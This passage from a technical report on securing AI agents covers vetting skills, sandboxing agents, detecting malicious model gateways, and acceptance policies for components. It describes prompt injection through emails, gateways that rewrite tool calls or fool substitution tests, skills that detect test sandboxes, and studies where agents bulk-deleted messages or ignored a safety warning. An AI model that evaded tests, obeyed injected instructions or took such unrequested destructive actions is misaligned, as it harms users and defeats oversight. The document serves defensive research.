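If a skill misbehaves in a small fraction *q* of runs, a tester needs about 3/*q* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Five runs, the most that Liu and colleagues gave each skill, are enough to catch most skills that misbehave half the time, but would almost always miss one that misbehaves in 1% of runs. Someone who used that skill ten times a day would still encounter the harm about once every ten days. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 300 runs, or five hours at a minute per run. A registry could spend that long on a popular skill but probably not on every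 new one.

The formula also assumes that *q* is the same in the test as in real use. If a skill is set to misbehave only from 1 January, *q* is zero in December and may be 100% afterwards, so even 10,000 runs in December would not reveal the problem. A tester can set the computer's clock forward, but this doesn't help when the change comes from outside, as when AIR replaced the web page that its skill linked to.

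A skill may also detect that it is being tested. Liu and colleagues used containers with 2 GB of memory, much less than a modern laptop has. A script can check for signs like this and do nothing harmful if it finds them. More realistic test machines make detection harder, but a tester can't know whether they are realistic enough.

A tester can find some of these conditions by reading the files and then create them on purpose, as SkillSentry does. Reading the files can also reveal code that a test never runs. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script during the tests because none of the skills' own files mentioned it.

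### What skills can reach

Pandey and colleagues measured what skills could do and treated whether their developers meant harm as a separate question. They examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp.com in July and August 2026. A language model read every file, and an agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox.

| Measure | What it covers | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
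| Threat | Signs that the author intends harm | 338 | 5.4% |
| Exposure | Potential for serious damage, given what the skill can reach | 3,089 | 49.0% |
| Capability | At least one sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network | 4,431 | 70.2% |

Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 315 showed signs of malice. A registry that removed every skill with such signs would therefore leave the other 1,306, about four fifths, in place. More popular skills also tended to have more exposure, presumably because they do more.

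Half of the skills could run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so in test runs. Most skills ran once, and one session uses few of a skill's functions. The test runs were also poor at detecting malice. Reading the files produced threat warnings for 303 listings and the test runs produced them for 44, with only 11 listings flagged by both methods.

The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were hacking tools offered openly, which some registries might choose to allow. The harmless verdicts have better support, because people read 140 of the skills rated harmless in full and found none malicious.

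A harmless skill can still do damage if the agent misuses it. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) had a language model list two to five harmful actions for each of the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, for a total of 1,590 actions. Their program then searched for settings that would lead an agent to take those actions without being told to. It could edit the files that describe the agent's personality, memory, user and recurring jobs, but was not allowed to request the harmful action or use tricks such as hidden instructions.

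The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one success. A separate language model judged 91.8% of the successful settings benign. With a skill for the chat service Slack, for example, the search added a "Digital Hygiene" principle and a recurring clean-up job, and the agent deleted messages in bulk.

The study shows that three quarters of popular skills can be dangerous, but not how often they are in normal use, because each search tried up to 125 configurations and stopped at the first success. Some settings were also less innocent than the rating suggests. The Slack principle, for example, discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. The tools were simulated, and the main agent used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model. On 25 of the skills, the success rate ranged from 32.5% to 75.3% across five models.

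Nevertheless, the failures are believable. Agents interpreted vague instructions in extreme ways, and one ignored a safety warning it had just read. In 68.7% of the successes, the search had changed the list of recurring jobs, which the agent runs without a user present. No attacker was involved, so checking the skill's author or scanning its files would not have helped. Nöther and colleagues also show why a test under one configuration is weak evidence about another.

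### Limiting what a skill can do

Confinement works regardless of who wrote the skill or why it went wrong. It usually starts with a file allowlist, which specifies the folders a component may read or change, and a network allowlist, which specifies the internet addresses it may contact. The operating system enforces these limits on the component and any program it starts.

A user needs to limit both network access and file access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code manual, explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys, while one that can change any file could tamper with the system to get network access. Together, the two lists would have prevented most of the damage from the fake Paperclip skills, because the agent could not have downloaded the attacker's script and the script could not have searched the machine for secrets.

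A network allowlist's protection depends on which addresses it includes. Claude Code's built-in filter checks the name of the site a program requests but does not look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as `github.com` can let data out, because an attacker can have an account there too.

A skill that can read a credential can steal it, so it is safer to keep credentials outside the sandbox, in a proxy that adds them to approved requests as they leave. Cloudflare offers this for its hosted sandboxes, and Docker (2026) does the same with model providers' keys for OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves. The skill never has the credential, but while it is running it can still misuse whatever the credential gives access to.

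Ideally, each skill would have its own permissions, but a sandbox usually covers the whole agent, so a text formatter gets the same access as a deployment tool. The skill format's `allowed-tools` field does not solve this, because it lists tools the agent may use without asking the user and does not block any others. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings that Pandey and colleagues could check used the field, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. A user can restrict a risky skill by running it in a separate agent with tighter limits.

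The agent's settings also need protection. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill can add instructions to the files that an agent reads at startup, where the agent can't distinguish them from the user's own. The instructions remain after the user deletes the skill. A skill can also change the configuration so that its commands run outside the sandbox next time.

### What agent products do by default

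Several agent products now include a sandbox, but their defaults differ. The table is based on Anthropic's manual, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (which covers its coding agent Codex), Zed's description of its code editor, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

| Product | Is the sandbox on by default? | Where commands can change files | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, the user turns it on | The working folder | Sites the user has approved |
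| Codex, on the user's computer | Yes | The workspace | None |
| Zed | Yes, for terminal and fetch tools | The project's folders, except Git's own | None |
| OpenClaw | No, it is optional | No sandbox limits until the user turns it on | No sandbox limits until the user turns it on |

These defaults protect files from changes better than they protect secrets. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, and Wiesen reports in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can read files almost anywhere. This access is fairly safe while the network is off, but once the user approves a site, a skill may be able to send that site anything the agent can read. Both products let users make particular files unreadable, which is worth doing for stored passwords and keys.

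Codex also makes its own configuration folders read-only, even inside the workspace. In the cloud version, secrets the user supplies are available during machine setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

A sandbox may also cover less than users expect. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. The sandbox would therefore not have confined `postmark-mcp`. To confine MCP servers, users have to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. If the built-in sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A firm that relies on the sandbox should change that default.

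### What confinement costs users

Without a sandbox, an agent has to ask before each risky command or run without limits. Wiesen writes that Codex users on Windows once had to approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that when they do stop, it is mostly to ask for internet access.

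A sandbox can therefore save time as well as improve safety, but it also stops some software from working. Docker, a common tool for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to run it outside. In May 2026, people on Cursor's forum reported that Cursor's sandbox had stopped programs from looking up internet addresses and made searches hang. These problems give users a reason to loosen the limits or turn the sandbox off.

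Building a sandbox that is both strict and convenient is difficult too. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox needed no administrator rights, but it blocked the network mainly by giving programs false connection settings, which a malicious program could ignore. The current version uses the Windows firewall and needs an administrator to set it up.

### A skill that reads email

Suppose a skill summarises a user's new emails each morning and answers the simple ones. It needs access to private messages, it reads text from strangers, and it can send data out. Pandey and colleagues found all three in 628 of their listings, about one in ten. The combination is dangerous even if the skill's author is honest, because a stranger could send an email telling the agent to forward the user's latest password-reset message.

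Observing the skill would help if its author were dishonest. A tester could fill a practice mailbox with invented emails, including a fake password-reset code, and check every outgoing message for the code and for unexpected recipients. If the skill copied every reply to an attacker, one run that sent a reply would probably expose it. If it copied only emails about invoices, the tester would catch it only if the mailbox included one. But no test can cover everything strangers might later write to the user.

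Confinement has to leave the skill enough access to do its job:

| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the skill's own folder only | Theft of other files | Misuse of the emails |
| Connection to the mail server only | Uploads to an attacker's server | Sending emails to the attacker |
| Password held by an outside proxy | Theft of the password | Sending emails with the user's account |
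| Permission to read and save drafts, but not to send | Sending emails without the user | A misleading summary or draft |

The usual controls in the first three rows leave the main danger in place, because the skill legitimately connects to the mail server and an attacker can use the same server to get data out. Removing the skill's permission to send mail prevents this, provided the mail server or the proxy enforces the limit. Telling the agent in SKILL.md not to send anything would not be enough, because it might follow instructions in a stranger's email instead.

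If the user also wants the skill to send replies, limiting it to people who have already written to the user doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker has written too. The safest choice is for the user to approve each message in a window that shows the full text and every recipient, including hidden ones. A user can review a few messages a day much more carefully than hundreds of requests to run commands.

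None of these controls stops the emails from reaching the company that runs the model. Anthropic points out that the files its agent reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. Someone who accepts the mail skill therefore also trusts that provider, and any gateway in between, with everything the skill reads.

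## Gateways: proving which model answered and that nothing was changed

A firm that wants to send its agents' requests through a gateway can install gateway software such as LiteLLM on its own server, or use a hosted gateway that someone else runs, such as OpenRouter.

A firm can vet installed gateway software like any other package, by pinning a version, checking who built it and comparing it with the source. These checks can still fail, as the compromised LiteLLM releases showed, and even gateway software that nobody has tampered with can have serious flaws. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its model provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM published fixes in August 2026. With installed software, the firm at least has the files and decides which version runs.

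A hosted gateway gives users no files to examine. Even if the operator publishes its source code, users can't normally tell whether the server runs that code, and the operator can change what the server runs at any time. Users therefore need evidence about each answer.

### What passes through a hosted gateway

When an agent contacts a provider directly, an encrypted connection stops anyone in between from reading or changing the messages. To use a gateway, the user replaces the provider's web address in the agent's settings with the gateway's address. The encrypted connection then ends at the gateway, which decrypts each request, chooses a provider, adds its own API key for that provider and opens a second encrypted connection. Outsiders can't read the messages on either connection, but the gateway's operator can read them all without breaking any encryption, because the user has set the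 agent to connect to the gateway.

In the table's example, a programmer has asked a coding agent to fix a failing build. A tool call is a request from the model for the agent to act, such as by running a command.

| Step | What passes through the gateway | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the request | The prompt, the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the user's key for the gateway | Copy the prompt, add instructions or pick a cheaper model |
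| The model replies with a tool call | `npm install lodash` | Replace `lodash` with a malicious package that has a similar name |
| The agent runs the command and sends back the result | The command's output and any files the agent read, including passwords in them | Copy the passwords |
| The model gives its final answer | An explanation and a count of the tokens used | Change the explanation or raise the count |

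The agent can't detect any of this, because nothing in a tool call ties it to the model that wrote it. The user may not know who the operators are. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets that access from a larger supplier, who uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the messages, but the developer has chosen only the reseller.

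### Tests of 428 gateways

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 hosted gateways, which they call routers. They bought access to 28 of them from Taobao, a second Chinese marketplace called Xianyu and shops built with Shopify, and found 400 free ones in public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper, describes the procedure:

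1. The researchers registered an account with the gateway.
2. They ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that involved installing packages, running commands and changing files.
3. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. A second agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

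They also let the gateways see decoy keys for Amazon's cloud and for a cryptocurrency wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to someone using a decoy Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to someone emptying the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional gateways attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only if the agent was running commands without asking the user. A buyer who tried either gateway with 20 requests would have found nothing wrong, and other gateways in the sample may have had conditions the tests never met. The figure of 17 is also a minimum, because an operator who copies a key without using it leaves no trace.

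In the sample, 2% of gateways altered tool calls. The sample comes from the cheapest part of the market and leaves out gateways for large firms, so this figure is not an estimate for well-known services.

An honest operator can also expose users by buying access from a less trustworthy one. The researchers set up badly secured gateways as bait, and other operators began routing customers' traffic through them, which the customers could not have known. The bait gateways handled about 2 billion tokens from strangers, including 99 passwords and keys from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking, so a single altered tool call could have given an attacker control of the machine.

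### What coding agents do with altered tool calls

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would stop a harmful tool call that a gateway had inserted. They wrote 400 of these calls and inserted each into three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The gateway inserted the calls in four ways, from replacing the model's whole reply to having a model rewrite it so that the harmful step sounded natural.

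None of the agents blocked any of the inserted calls, even in their more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the inserted call didn't come from the model. Some agents ask a model to review risky commands, but the review request went through the same gateway.

This result is less absolute than it sounds. Fu and colleagues used only three tasks, ran each combination once, and left out the mode in which a person approves each command. Some people using that mode would have noticed something wrong. Still, a user who looked only at the agents' results would probably not have suspected anything, because the agents completed nearly as many tasks as before, with a drop of about 7 percentage points at most.

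Passing tests don't rule out tampering either. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, had a gateway add a security weakness to a model's code. On a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the visible tests contained the weakness, because the tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it was safe.

Users can add their own checks, such as an allowlist that blocks commands using unapproved websites or packages. An allowlist stopped every attack in tests by Liu, Shou and colleagues, but only 31% to 44% of attacks in tests by Fu and colleagues. The results probably differ because the attacks were different. Liu, Shou and colleagues used commands that fetched something from an unapproved source, which an allowlist detects, while many of Fu and colleagues' attacks wrote bad code or edited files. The allowlist stopped no attacks when Liu,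 Shou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about it and used an approved website.

When a model reviewed each command through a direct connection to its provider, it stopped 39% to 64% of Fu and colleagues' attacks, depending on the model and the kind of insertion. About half of the commands blocked by one reviewing model were harmless. A sandbox limits what an altered command can do, but it can't show who wrote the command.

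### Tool permissions and bills

A gateway can fail its users without attacking them outright. In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 paid gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the official price.

They found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies about code and software setup. This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If one paid gateway in 28 is malicious, a random sample of 20 has about a 48% chance of containing none. The requests were also single questions that involved no passwords or tool use, so they might not have triggered an attack.

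Tool permissions were less reliable. Four gateways returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the researchers had disallowed them. One gateway returned 24 of these, and all 30 were to a harmless dummy tool. The official services returned none. The cause may be a poor conversion between message formats, and none of the gateways returned any disallowed calls in a second round of tests. Even so, an agent should refuse tool calls that the user has disallowed instead of relying on the gateway to remove them.

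The bills were more worrying, because five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three gateways reported about 4,400. Nearly all of those 4,400 were cached tokens, meaning text the provider had already processed. Either a long hidden instruction added to every request or a false count would produce this pattern.

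Six gateways let users read their account balance, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of them was among the five with inflated token counts, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. Because the bill matched the price list, only a comparison with the official token count revealed the inflation.

### Testing which model answered

Model substitution and tampering are separate problems. A gateway can send a request to a cheaper model than the user paid for without changing any of the text, or it can use the right model and alter the answer. Asking the model for its name doesn't reveal a substitution, because the operator controls the reply, including the field that names the model. Outsiders therefore have to judge which model answered from how it behaves.

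Wu and colleagues used questions that an expensive model can answer and cheaper ones usually can't:

1. They asked the two advertised models and three cheaper ones 96 questions, three times each.
2. For each advertised model, they chose 27 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of the cheaper models usually missed.
3. They asked each question five times through the gateway and five times through the official service. That makes 135 requests each way, or 270 for one model at one gateway.
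4. They compared the shares of correct answers, using 25 of the questions for the main result, and flagged the gateway if the gap was too large to be plausible as chance.

To find out what this test can detect, they mixed real answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from a cheaper model and ran the test on 1,000 simulated gateways for each mixture. The table shows how often the test flagged these gateways.

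| Model secretly used instead of GPT-6 Astra | 10% of requests | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Flash | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A few hundred requests are therefore enough to detect a gateway that completely replaces the advertised model with any of these models. But an operator who sent a quarter of the traffic to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same maker, would almost always pass. The real detection rates are probably lower, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models. The test flagged none of the simulated gateways that used only the advertised model.

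The test flagged seven of the ten cheap real gateways and two of the other ten. The worst gateway answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. Price seems likely to matter, but with so few gateways, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Retesting after 11 to 18 days changed the verdict for 7 of 35 combinations of gateway and model. One gateway that charged the official price did well at first but later fell 25 percentage points behind. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, as would be expected if some of the traffic had gone to an older model.

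A flag doesn't prove substitution, because hidden instructions can also lower a score. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after someone removed an instruction about refusing questions. Wu and colleagues therefore didn't accuse any gateway of using the wrong model.

Other tests compare a large sample of replies with a sample from the genuine model, or match replies against a fingerprint, a profile of how a known model responds. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services used across 187 research papers. Fingerprints failed to match the advertised model at 45.8% of the endpoints the audit checked. Wu and colleagues report that only three of the 17 services went through the full tests, so the rate may not apply to the others.

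All of these methods assume that the operator isn't trying to defeat them. An operator who recognises the test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Published questions are especially easy to recognise, so testers need to keep writing new ones. An operator can also fake a fingerprint. GhostPrint, a method cited by Wu and colleagues, trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

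Tests of which model answered are also poor at detecting tampering. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the gateway changed a tool call and then had the same model rewrite the text around it. A statistical comparison with the genuine model detected a difference in only 54% of these runs, because most of the reply came from that model.

Testing also requires access to the official service for comparison. Many people use a gateway because they can't get that access, so the users who most need the test often can't run it.

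### Replies signed by the provider

A signature from the model provider would show more directly whether anything was changed. Luo and colleagues designed sign-c, a system in which the provider signs each tool call and a small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts.

In the sign-c system, the provider signs a digest of the parts of a reply that determine what the agent does, which are the names, arguments and order of the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. Signing the whole reply would cause false alarms, because honest gateways often reorder fields or change spacing. The signature also covers a digest of the request and the position in the conversation, so a gateway operator can't reuse an old reply. If the gateway changes `lodash` to another package in a tool call, the digest no longer matches.

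The operator could also remove the signature and hope the user thinks the provider doesn't sign. To prevent this, the checking program has to know in advance which providers sign and with which keys. It must get this information directly from the provider or when the user installs the program, because the gateway could alter anything that passes through the gateway.

Luo and colleagues tested the system by running the provider's side themselves on new-api, a popular gateway program. The system rejected every altered reply and no honest ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time. That overhead is no obstacle, but a provider would have to choose to run the system.

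The signature doesn't cover ordinary text, token counts or the model's name, so a gateway operator could still change an explanation or inflate a bill. Liu, Shou and colleagues propose signing the model's name as well, which would let users catch a gateway that had asked the provider for a cheaper model. Signing a reply can't protect a password in the request, because the operator has already read it. To protect such data, sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message between the user and the provider, except for the parts the gateway needs to forward it.

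### Signed receipts for each change

Some gateways change messages for good reasons. They might add a company's rules to every prompt or remove customers' names from answers. A signature that fails after any change would be useless for these gateways.

Guan's proposal, AEX, lets each party sign a receipt for what it changed. When the firm's gateway adds the rules, it signs a statement that links the digest of the user's request to the digest of the longer request. The final signer links that second digest to the answer. The user can follow these links from the original request to the answer and check that only approved parties changed anything. The user also chooses how strict the check is and can, for example, ignore a tracking number that the gateway adds.

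The receipts show that a change was made and who made it, but not whether it was sensible. A dishonest gateway that signs the final statement itself can also put a valid signature on a false answer, so a user who distrusts the gateway needs the provider to sign its own output. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which model weights ran or that there were no hidden instructions. So far, AEX is a prototype that Guan has tested locally.

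### A signed record of the route

The other two proposals don't need the provider's help. They use a hardware enclave, which runs a program in isolation so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what it is doing. The hardware can also sign a statement containing the program's digest, which lets a remote user check which program is running.

Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, use an enclave to enforce a contract between the user and the gateway. The contract lists the providers and models the gateway may use, which one it must try first, when it may switch to another, and the prices. A user might require the gateway to try Claude Opus 5 first and allow GPT-6 Astra only if that request times out. If the gateway used GPT-6 Astra without trying Claude Opus 5, the user's program would reject the result, even though the contract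 lists that model.

After each answer, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the provider's reported token count, the resulting charge and a digest of the answer. This would prevent the inflated bills that Wu and colleagues found, since the operator could no longer add hidden text or change the count in transit. The record would still repeat any error in the provider's own count.

The extra checks added less than half a millisecond in nearly all of the software tests. The trial on real enclave hardware covered only 30 requests, each using a single provider. Wang and Tian note that the record shows which model the gateway requested, not what the provider ran.

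### A gateway its operator can't read

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put as little as possible inside the enclave. Their gateway, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles messages, and records its digest in a public log.
2. The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code, builds it and confirms that the digest matches.
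3. At the start of each session, the enclave sends a signed statement of the program it is running. A small program on the user's machine compares this with the expected digest.
4. If they match, the user's program sends the request over a connection that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged.

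The operator still handles accounts and billing, but receives only token counts and other details about the traffic. The gateway blocked every kind of attack that Liu, Shou and colleagues had described. The gateway took 5.7 milliseconds to handle a small request, 2 milliseconds more than it took without an enclave. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds, which is short compared with the second or so a model needs to answer.

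Users have to trust the code, so Xie and colleagues kept it to 851 lines. They planted ten flaws in it to test whether coding agents could review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Review is needed because the enclave's statement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. An operator could run a malicious gateway in an enclave and get an accurate statement about it. Only a user who had reviewed the code and expected a different digest would refuse to connect.

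The design also has weaknesses that no code review would find. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, although researchers have broken other enclaves. The operator can also see the size and timing of each piece of an answer as it streams, and earlier research has reconstructed text from that alone. Padding the pieces to equal sizes would help, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

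### What users can get today

The proposals protect against different things, and the choice depends partly on who is willing to take part.

| Proposal | Does the provider have to take part? | What the user has to trust | Can the operator read the messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | Yes | The provider and its signing key | Yes, unless the optional encryption is on |
| AEX | Yes, if the user distrusts the gateway | Every signer in the chain | Yes |
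| Wang and Tian's signed record | No | The enclave, its code and the provider | No |
| AEGIS | No | The enclave, its code and the provider | No |

Provider signatures would be the simplest option for users, but they don't appear to be available. In April 2026 Liu, Shou and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. In November Wu and colleagues wrote that the ordinary gateway services they tested supported neither signatures nor enclaves.

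Some gateways already use enclaves, such as RedPill and OpenGradient's tee-gateway. According to Xie and colleagues, users of these gateways can check the enclave only after sending a message, which is too late to protect a password. These gateways also run much more code inside the enclave than AEGIS does. Counted the same way, tee-gateway has 10,434 lines and AEGIS has 1,236, which means far fewer users could review tee-gateway's code.

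Dishonest gateway operators have no reason to adopt these methods, but honest ones could use them to prove which model answered and that nothing was changed. A firm could then refuse to use any gateway without that proof. At present that would rule out nearly every hosted gateway, so a firm with sensitive traffic is better off connecting directly to the model provider or running its own gateway.

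None of the four proposals proves which model the provider ran. They can show that a request for Claude Opus 5 reached Anthropic and that the answer came back unchanged, but if a provider secretly used a smaller model, every signature and record would still be valid. Ruling that out would require the provider to run the model itself in attested hardware. Some services do this and let users check the software before sending a prompt, but those users can choose only from the models the services host. Everyone else has to trust the provider about which model answered, even over a direct connection.

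## Combining the evidence into an acceptance rule

A developer who has checked a component's signature, provenance and scan results still has to decide what to do with it. A firm that faces this decision many times a week needs a written rule. A plain yes or no is too crude, because many good components have no attestation and some malicious ones have a valid one. Four outcomes work better:

- Refuse, if a check gives the wrong answer, such as a signature from an unexpected repository.
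- Wait, if nothing looks wrong but the release is so new that nobody has had time to find a problem.
- Accept with limits, if the component comes from the right place but asks for more access than the evidence justifies.
- Accept, if the evidence is good enough for the access the component needs.

The firm should work out what the component could damage before it looks at the evidence, because that determines how much evidence it needs. It should also treat missing evidence differently from a failed check. Tighter permissions or a sandbox can make up for a missing attestation, but not for a check that shows the package is a lookalike.

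CoSAI recommends that users check a model's signer against the organisation's policy first, then the files' integrity, then any other signed claims. The policy can include conditions that no signature covers, such as a ban on pickle files.

### One firm's rule for four components

Suppose a firm sells garden tools online. Its staff reach language models through a gateway that the firm installed as a package. An agent fills in customs forms, a small open model sorts customers' emails into six categories, and a chatbot uses a supplier's catalogue to answer questions. The firm has four decisions to make.

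| | Gateway update | New skill for customs forms | Revised email model | Catalogue refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Attestation from the expected repository and workflow; contents match the public source; at least seven days old | Publisher confirmed on the maker's own website; a person has read every file; clean test runs with decoy passwords | Publisher's signature on all files, or a pinned commit that the firm has copied; no pickle files or scripts; good results on 500 old emails | Supplier's signature on the list of digests; number of products and prices in the usual range |
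| Permissions | Provider keys with spending limits; connections to the providers only | One folder, no network | Reads an email and returns one of six labels | The chatbot can quote it but has no tools |
| Fresh check | Every new version | Any changed file; a new model in the agent; a request for more access | Every revision; a plan to give the model tools | Every release |
| Revocation | A security warning; an unexpected connection | A report about the publisher; an attempt to use the network | A false claim by the publisher; news of poisoned training data | A report of bad records |
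| Monday's outcome | Wait | Accept with limits | Accept | Refuse |

The gateway release came out on Saturday, so the firm waits until the next Saturday. The gateway holds keys to every model provider, so a mistake could do serious damage, and the old version still works. The same wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined within three hours.

The skill requests network access to look up tariff codes. The firm refuses it and puts a copy of the code list in the skill's folder. Its reviewer also checks what the scripts install. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes an attack, demonstrated by researchers at SafeDep in January 2026, on scripts that install a package without specifying a version. When the reviewer reads the script, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it on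 its next run, even though the skill hasn't changed. The firm therefore requires an exact version and digest for everything a script installs.

The model gets full acceptance even though nobody outside its maker can check how it was trained. The firm's program ignores everything in the model's answer except the six labels, so a backdoor could do little more than send an email to the wrong department. If the firm later wants the model to write replies, it will need to decide again whether to accept the model.

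The catalogue has a valid signature but 40% fewer products than on Sunday, so the firm keeps Sunday's version and phones the supplier. A seven-day wait would not suit a catalogue that changes every night.

### Revoking an acceptance

To revoke an acceptance, the firm has to find and stop every copy of the component, go back to the last good version and replace every credential the component could have read. Firms easily get the last step wrong. LiteLLM's October attack began with a key that the company had removed from GitHub but never cancelled. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes a similar mistake at the software company Grafana Labs. On 11 May, the day of the TanStack attack, its staff noticed suspicious activity and replaced many of their GitHub tokens but missed one. Attackers used it to keep reading the company's repositories and sent a ransom demand on 16 May.

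Listing a component's credentials is much easier when accepting it than during an emergency, so the garden firm records them next to the pinned digest. Each acceptance also expires after 90 days, which gives someone a reason to check whether the project has changed hands or the skill is no longer used.

### Policy engines

A policy engine is a program that compares evidence with written rules and returns a decision. SLSA separates provenance, which records what happened, from policy, which determines whether that was good enough. A firm can run the engine in its build pipeline to block packages that break the rules before they reach its servers.

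Automatic rules also block good software. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how often this happens with pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. For example, installation fails if earlier releases had provenance and the new one has none.

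With this setting on, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

Santos-Grueiro also applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never had any evidence, so there was no loss to detect. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not whose repository it names.

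A drop in evidence is therefore a good reason to wait for human review, but not to refuse permanently. The reviewer should approve one exact version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 GitHub repositories that exempted whole packages from the rule. A project that exempted all of axios, a popular web library, to get a legitimate release would also have let in the malicious version 0.30.4.

### Verification summaries

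Checking every attestation for a package and everything it depends on takes a lot of work, and few firms can do it. A Verification Summary Attestation lets one trusted party do the checking for others. According to SLSA's *Verification summary*, it works as follows:

1. A verifier collects a package's attestations and compares them with a policy.
2. It signs a short summary of the result.
3. The user checks that signature and the package's digest, and doesn't need the original attestations.

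A summary for the garden firm's gateway might contain these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Package digest | `5678…` |
| Verifier | `https://example.com/publication_verifier` |
| Time of the check | 7 December 2026, 09:30 UTC |
| Policy | The policy's web address and digest |
| Result | PASSED |
| Level of the package | Build Level 3 |
| Levels of its dependencies | 5 at Level 3, 7 at Level 2, 1 at Level 1 |

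The user has to decide in advance which signers to accept for each verifier. For example, a summary from Google Cloud Deploy is acceptable with Google's signature but not with GitHub's. If the summary's dependency field is empty, the package has no dependencies, but if the field is absent, the verifier makes no claim about them.

A software maker can use a summary to keep its suppliers or an unannounced security fix confidential, but users then can't repeat the check. The format also has no expiry date, so each user has to decide how old a summary may be. A summary can't be more reliable than the evidence behind it. For example, a verifier that required the expected builder, repository and workflow would have signed PASSED for the malicious TanStack packages.

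At least two policy engines, Macaron and Develocity Provenance Governor, produce these summaries. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* recommends Macaron for delegating checks and for saving results that would take a lot of computation to reproduce. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes Develocity Provenance Governor.

### Waiting before installing a release

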